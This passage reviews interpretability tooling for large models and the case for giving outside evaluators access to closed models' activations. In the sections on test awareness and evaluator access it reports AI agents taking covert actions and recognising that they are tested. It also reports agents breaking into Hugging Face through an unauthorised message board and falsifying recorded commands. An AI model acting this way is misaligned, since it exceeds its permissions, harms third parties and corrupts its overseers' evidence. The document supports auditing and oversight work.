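Most organisations run open models with inference software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source library. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that vLLM does not support reading or changing important internal states. Inference software gets much of its speed from techniques that make these states hard to read or change.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the main obstacles to reading a model's activations while inference software is running it. The software records a fixed sequence of GPU operations and replays it for each new token, so no ordinary program code runs between layers. It merges the steps of attention into one operation that never writes out the attention weights. It reuses memory as soon as possible, so later calculations soon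 overwrite the activations. It also processes tokens from many users together, so a researcher has to work out which rows of activations belong to which request.

Another difficulty with large models is that their activations are spread over several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer. In a Llama 3.1 405B layer split over eight GPUs, each GPU computes 16 of the 128 attention heads and 6,656 of the 53,248 neurons. The GPUs then add up their partial results, so each has a full copy of the residual stream. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs or servers hold different layers.

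A researcher can therefore read the residual stream at a layer by copying it from any one GPU in the group that holds the layer. Steering requires making the same change on every GPU in the group, or their copies will no longer match. Reading all the neurons requires collecting the slices and joining them. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering, reports that vLLM keeps the residual stream as two separate lists, so code that edits it has to work on their sum.

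### Putting the hooks back

A hook is code that runs when the model reaches a chosen point and copies or changes the activation there. Hooks in PyTorch, the standard software for building these models, interrupt the recorded sequence and make the GPU wait while data moves to the computer's main memory. DMI-Lib, software by Yu and colleagues, includes the copying in the recorded sequence. The GPU writes each activation to a reserved area of its own memory, and a separate process moves it out while the model keeps running.

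The post *vLLM-Lens* describes a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that works with much larger models. The tool handles both kinds of parallelism and tracks which tokens belong to which request. The team used it to run three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 1.2 GPU-hours.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) applies the logit lens and steering to models split over four 48 GB GPUs. The method saves activations while the model generates text and converts them all to token scores at the end, which avoids storing a score for every vocabulary token at every layer.

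| Software | Largest model tested | Extra running time | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Qwen3 14B | 34–60% | Interrupts the recorded sequence |
| NNsight, run locally | Qwen3 14B | 54–71% | Same |
| DMI-Lib | Qwen3 14B | 0.4–6.8% | Limited by the link between GPU and main memory |
| vLLM-Lens | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | About 20%, measured on a 30B model | Residual stream only |
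| Desai and colleagues' system | Llama 3.1 70B | Not measured | Logit lens and steering |

The percentages have different baselines. Yu and colleagues measured the first three tools with seven hooks per layer on Hugging Face's software, which is roughly ten times slower than vLLM according to *vLLM-Lens*. A tool that slows vLLM by 20% can therefore be much faster than the first three. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight was about as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but 1.9 times slower on four.

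Desai and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 41 times, but only compared with a method that runs layers repeatedly, and only on Llama 3.1 8B. With the 70B model, their system generated about 20 tokens per second. Their figures need confirmation because one table still has a note to replace dummy values, and another lists steering results for layers 35 and 62 of the 8B model, which has 32 layers.

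Software cannot move data faster than the link to main memory allows. Llama 3.1 405B produces only 83 MB of residual stream per second when it writes 20 tokens per second, but about 20 GB per second when it reads a prompt at 5,000 tokens per second. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded the link with 325 hooks that also captured attention weights while a model read prompts, and the run took about seven to eight times as long as normal. Skipping some requests cut the extra time in one test from 692% to 56%, but nobody can inspect the skipped requests later. Ko and colleagues advise developers to hook as few internal states as possible.

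### Running experiments on shared models

Researchers without a cluster can use a large model that someone else hosts. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this, consisting of NNsight, a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs NNsight experiments on shared open models.

The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code that specifies which activations to read or change. NNsight converts the code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. If the model is split over several GPUs, each one receives the full list and applies it to its own slice. The service returns only the values the researcher asked to save, which can make the download much smaller. Downloading the residual stream of the 100,000-token transcript would take almost two hours at 60 MB per second,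 the network speed in one of the team's tests, while a difference between two logits is a few bytes.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running models on their own cluster. Larger models took longer to load on the cluster, whereas NDIF had them already loaded. Sending an activation-patching experiment over the network added a delay that was roughly the same for all model sizes. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, this delay was shorter than the loading time saved. NDIF was also much faster at patching than Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers, because Petals has to send activations to the researcher and back.

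The team also surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores 25%. Better open models were available, so the team suspects that engineering and infrastructure problems were part of the reason researchers didn't use them.

NDIF is free, but its publicly funded hardware is open only to researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Others can install NNsight on their own machines. The largest model featured in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, which is far behind the best open models of late 2026. Users can request other models, but a trillion-parameter model would take up much of a shared service's memory.

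### Experts, long reasoning and agents

Many of the largest open models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few experts but all of them have to be in memory. Memory use therefore grows with the total number of parameters, while computation grows much more slowly. In the vLLM-Lens tests, the probes took less than five minutes on Kimi K2.5 with 16 GPUs, and almost six minutes on the 745-billion-parameter GLM-5 with 20 GPUs.

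Methods that work on the residual stream need little adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, because the experts' outputs are combined there. The hook in *VERS* edits the stream after that point. Neurons are harder to study because a neuron has no activation for a token if its expert didn't run, and the experts may be on different servers. Interventions can also change the routing. If the router scores two experts at 0.51 and 0.49, a small steering vector may switch the token to the other expert and make the output jump. A gradient describes smooth changes and won't predict that jump, so researchers should record which experts ran before and after an intervention.

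Long reasoning makes experiments slower because a model can read thousands of tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. At 20 tokens per second, a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens takes 17 minutes. Testing whether a steering vector changes how often the model cheats may require a hundred runs with the vector and a hundred without, although a server can process many of them together. Patching activations between runs also stops making sense once their chains of thought differ by a few words, because token 5,000 in one no longer corresponds to token 5,000 in the other.

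The same problem affects agents, whose actions also change what they read next. One solution is to keep the transcript unchanged up to a chosen step, change one thing there, and sample only the next step many times. This isolates the immediate effect of the change but misses effects that appear only in later steps.

An agent's steps are also natural points for a measurement that needs little memory. Ko and colleagues include a probe that reads one activation just before the agent acts and estimates the chance that the agent is about to follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. Storing these activations for 200 steps on Llama 3.1 405B would take about 6.5 MB at one layer. The probe can stop a suspicious action, but the model may have made the decision thousands of tokens earlier.

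### What the main methods cost

The figures in the table are for each method applied to the 100,000-token transcript on Llama 3.1 405B, except where another model is named. One reading means running the model once over the whole transcript, which takes about 20 seconds on 16 GPUs under the assumption above. The percentages exclude the computation used for attention.

| Method | Preparation | Cost on the transcript |
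|---|---|---|
| Deleting each of 200 steps in turn | None | About 100 readings, with caching |
| Linear probe, one layer | Labelled examples | One 25-millionth of a reading |
| Steering vector | Averages over contrasting prompts | Almost nothing per token, but the model has to write new text for each test |
| Logit lens, all layers | None | 65% of a reading |
| Jacobian lens, all layers | Gradients on about a thousand prompts | 74% of a reading |
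| Sparse autoencoder, 131,000 features, one layer | 40 billion tokens: 22,500 GPU-hours or 1.3 PB | 0.5% of a reading |
| Activation patching, every layer and token | A second prompt to patch from | 12.6 million partial readings |
| Gradient estimate of those patches | Same | Two or three readings |
| Activation oracle | 90 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B | One short written answer per question |
| Natural language autoencoder | At least 576 GPU-hours for Gemma 3 27B | 25,000 written tokens for 50 activations, 50 million for all tokens at one layer |
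| Attribution graph | A transcoder covering every layer | Not practical; a prompt of tens of words takes a person hours |

The logit lens takes little compute at one layer and a few tokens, but a lot at every layer and token, because each reading multiplies the activation by an output table with 128,000 rows. The largest difference in compute is between patching and its gradient estimate. At five seconds per patch, patching every layer and token separately would take 16 GPUs about two years. The gradient estimate takes about a minute, but it assumes each patch has a linear effect and can be badly wrong for large changes. A sensible compromise is to use gradients to pick a few hundred candidates and then patch those.

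### Limits that more hardware would leave

With enough money, a research group can buy disks for the 413 GB and GPUs for a trillion-parameter model, and hire engineers to write the hooks. The shared services and the 1.2 GPU-hours for Kimi K2.5 suggest that many groups can already afford probes and steering. Training large dictionaries for every layer is still a job for companies, mostly because of the cost.

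Other problems remain even for laboratories that have both the hardware and the access. Anthropic's probe and its activation verbaliser gave conflicting results on whether Claude knew it was being tested, and more computing power could not have settled which was right because nobody had true labels. OpenAI's formula for autoencoder error on GPT-4 includes a minimum that adding features cannot remove. A complete record of attention weights would show where each head attended but would not explain why.

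Exhaustive search doesn't help much either, because models can compensate when a researcher disables one component. A thorough search would also have to test components in pairs. For one transcript on Llama 3.1 405B, the 12.6 million combinations of layer and token make about 79 trillion pairs. That is too many to test, so researchers need a good hypothesis about which components work together before they start patching.

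## How outside researchers can be given access to model internals

Outsiders can study the internals of Claude, GPT or Gemini only with the developer's permission. The argument for granting access was at first a general one about the limits of testing, but by 2026 it relied heavily on models' ability to recognise when they are being tested.

### Why querying a model is not enough

An audit based only on inputs and outputs can show that a failure exists, but not that there are no others. Casper and colleagues based their 2024 argument on this limitation. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying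 fault.

Auditors who see only the final output can't tell which part of the system produced it. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked an answer the model would have given. In the second case, anyone who stole the weights could get the answer.

White-box access helps auditors find failures faster. With gradients, they can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a harmful answer instead of guessing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on open models and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Auditors can also alter the activations directly, which may provoke a failure whose trigger they would never have guessed, or fine-tune the model to see whether a harmful ability returns.

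Casper and colleagues also argue for interpretability with the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. Test conversations can only provide examples of how the model behaves. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. With current models, a classifier probably could tell, but that would prove little, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

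Interpretability is the least proven reason to give outside researchers access to model internals. In Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned Haiku model, a natural language autoencoder helped, but most runs without access to the training data still failed. Gradient-based attacks and unrestricted fine-tuning are useful even if nobody understands the activations.

### When the model recognises the test

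Apollo Research wrote *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. The paper starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the model recognises those too.

The main behavioural evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. When they removed o3's remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

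Because the researchers changed only the reasoning, the result is evidence that the remarks affected o3's behaviour. Ordinary customers can't repeat the experiment, since OpenAI's API returns reasoning only in encrypted form. But a provider could let evaluators read the reasoning, rewrite it and resume the run. This would be a much smaller concession than white-box access, because the experiment doesn't require activations or weights.

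If a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down, editing the text can't remove the suspicion. Apollo Research points instead to Anthropic's experiments with steering Claude away from test awareness, which outsiders can't run. It proposes giving external evaluators access to raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company uses steering vectors in its own safety tests, Apollo Research says outsiders should get an equivalent tool. More generally, it says they should get the same kinds of access as internal evaluators, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Apollo Research evaluates models for a living, so it would benefit from these rules.

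It also argues that signals in activations are harder to hide through training than signals in text, which is plausible but not guaranteed. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer could have both, which is a reason to let outsiders build probes that the developer does not train against.

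### Five ways to give access

| Arrangement | Analysis it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research API that returns activations | Probes, autoencoder features, training activation readers | Detailed outputs can reveal weights |
| Endpoint with steering | Testing how behaviour changes when a representation is weaker or stronger | Outsiders may depend on the developer's vectors |
| Outsiders' code on the developer's servers | Almost anything, including patching and gradients | The developer has to check the code and its results |
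| Secure room or isolated machine | Everything, including full circuit analysis and fine-tuning | Slow, and open to few people |
| Evaluators inside the company | Whatever employees can do, plus observing training and decisions | The company may control what they publish |

An API can leak weights even if it never returns them directly. Suppose it returns both the input $x$ and the output $y$ of one linear step inside the model, so that $y = Wx$. With as many independent inputs as $x$ has numbers, an outsider can put the inputs side by side in a table $X$ and the outputs in a table $Y$, and calculate

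$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

At the width of Llama 3.1 405B, that takes 16,384 tokens, or a few dozen pages of text, plus some extra to average out rounding errors. If the API returned the final internal state and all the logits, the same calculation would recover the output table, without the unknown change of coordinates that remained after the attack on OpenAI's models. Returning the residual stream at one middle layer is much safer, because the steps between layers are not linear. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

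A steering endpoint can be as simple as a switch that subtracts the developer's test-awareness vector from the model's activations. Evaluators could run their usual tests with the switch on and off, without seeing the activations. But they would have to trust that the vector does what the developer claims, and they couldn't compare it with random vectors. Letting them submit their own vectors would solve both problems.

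Running an outsider's code is the most flexible remote option, and Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access". In one proposed version, outsiders write and debug their analysis on a mock model and mock data, then submit the code to run on the real ones. NDIF already does something similar for open models.

The developer would still have to prevent the code from leaking weights through its results. Limiting the size of those results helps a great deal. At one megabyte a day, copying a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take over 2,000 years. A megabyte can hold hundreds of thousands of probe scores, but only about 30 full activations.

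Auditors who need unrestricted access can work on site at the developer. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Hardware and cryptography may eventually offer the same security remotely. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a claim without seeing the data behind it. They conclude that such tools probably have to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

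Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, which outsiders who test only the finished version cannot do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions could not have caught several recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development.

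### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that people writing a report can state which level its evaluators had. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, versions without safety training, filters switched off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, summary of internal test results, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
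| AL2 | Log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's examples, the filters' responses | How the company ran its own tests, settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, all logits, fine-tuning towards any objective | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

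Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies and suggest it for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. AL2 would restore the log-odds measurements that newer APIs have removed, but AL3 matters more for interpretability because probes, steering and patching require it. Charnock and colleagues classify reading activations as grey-box access, yet they leave it out of AL2. A level between the two, with activations from a few layers and a steering endpoint, would provide most of what Apollo Research wants for studying test awareness.

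### What the EU Code and US state laws provide

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and a Code of Practice sets out how signatories should do this. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house evaluators under the Code includes the chain of thought and, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and logits.

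The Code is less clear about outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that it promises them "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. It may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they match their three access levels to these standards. On this reading, AL1 is the minimum and access to activations goes beyond the current state of the art. The Code also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, it provides for outside access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to their chains of thought.

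Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. Apollo Research wants official guidelines to define state-of-the-art access to include activations. If companies' own evaluators routinely use activations and steering, it is harder to argue that outsiders can do equivalent work without them.

Apollo Research argues that models that can detect when they are being tested could undermine the risk assessments required by California's SB 53 and the aims of New York's RAISE Act, but it doesn't identify a provision in either US law that entitles outsiders to a model's internals. It suggests the federal government's rules for buying AI as another way to set access standards. American evaluators have depended on agreements with individual companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), several companies have also signed a White House accord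 pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### What evaluators have had in practice

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as far as public information showed, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Outside evaluators also had little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had longer with Mythos 5.1, but its ten business days were still half of what the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government evaluators more access to safeguards, letting the British and American institutes test several versions of the companies' filters.

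Evaluators' reports describe much better access to documents, staff and written reasoning than to activations. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. None of them could veto the report, but each could leave the project without the public finding out. METR also says that, to protect its relationships with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

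The limits of transcripts were clearest after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Henry points out that the 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability".

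OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 selected transcripts, then provided the larger set after they reported gaps. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified some of the recorded commands, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. There was far too much text for the investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol misrepresented what it read.

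Activations would have given the investigators evidence that didn't depend on the agents' own accounts. OpenAI may still be able to regenerate many of the activations by running the encrypted model over the saved transcripts. It is less certain that anyone could interpret them, because the transcripts often run to millions of tokens and current methods work poorly at that length.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it began giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Some earlier arrangements were still in effect then. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked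 only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but made no redactions.

The first results from the new access came in November and concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR had extensive private data for this work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

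METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR was still able to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk. An outsider who found a deceptive feature in Claude's activations might also have to withhold the evidence, because it could reveal how the model works.

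### What developers object to

The most serious objection to giving outsiders access is that the weights could be stolen. Every additional organisation with access is another target for attackers, and evaluators are usually much smaller than the companies they evaluate. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses.

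That is a strong argument against sending weights to evaluators, but a much weaker one against access in which the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the added risk to roughly the level of existing practices. Evaluators could also misuse the models they are allowed to run. For example, Charnock and colleagues describe someone using a version without safety training to help with a cyberattack. The risk of misuse applies to AL1 as much as to AL3, and logging every query and limiting access to what a task requires would reduce it.

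Trade secrets are harder to protect, because people remember what they learn. An evaluator who works with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. Financial auditors handle similar problems with confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. These measures don't remove the conflict between protecting secrets and publishing evidence, as METR's redacted assessment shows.

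Activations recorded from real conversations also raise a privacy problem. They are effectively user data, because language models trained to read activations can often identify the conversation an activation came from. Evaluators can use invented prompts for most purposes, but they need real conversations to test whether a model behaves differently with real users. For that test, the developer could run the evaluators' probe on its own servers and return only aggregate figures, such as the share of conversations in which the probe was active.

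Access also takes up staff time. Engineers have to build the interfaces, check the code and supervise visitors, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer describe the version customers get. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A steering switch or an interface for probes should cost far less, particularly if the company already uses the same tool internally. Standard terms would save some of the time now spent negotiating each evaluation.

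Developers may also doubt that outsiders would use the access well. Few people have experience with activations from a frontier model, and a misinterpreted probe could lead to a false alarm or false reassurance. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point about METR's new access, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that poor audits can do harm by creating unjustified trust. But they also warn that outside researchers will struggle to develop better methods without access, so withholding it until they have more experience would prolong the shortage of experienced researchers.

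Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also resist access because a thorough audit might reveal weak performance or careless risk management and expose them to legal claims. Voluntary access is least dependable when a company has serious problems to hide, because it then has the strongest reason to refuse.

### Do large open models reduce the need?

Open-weight models partly solve the skills problem. Researchers can practise on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and test whether a probe or steering method works at that size without needing permission. They could then bring tested code to a closed model, which would shorten the visit and make the request easier to approve. Public funding for shared hardware would help researchers do this preparation.

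For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations, and calls this a proxy. The evidence on surrogate models supports treating it as only a proxy, especially for the errors that investigators most want to explain. An open model also can't show whether Claude or GPT has detected that it is being tested, because that depends on how its developer trained it.

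The proxy would have been least useful in the Hugging Face case, because neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query the model that carried out most of the attack, so nobody could have checked the proxy.
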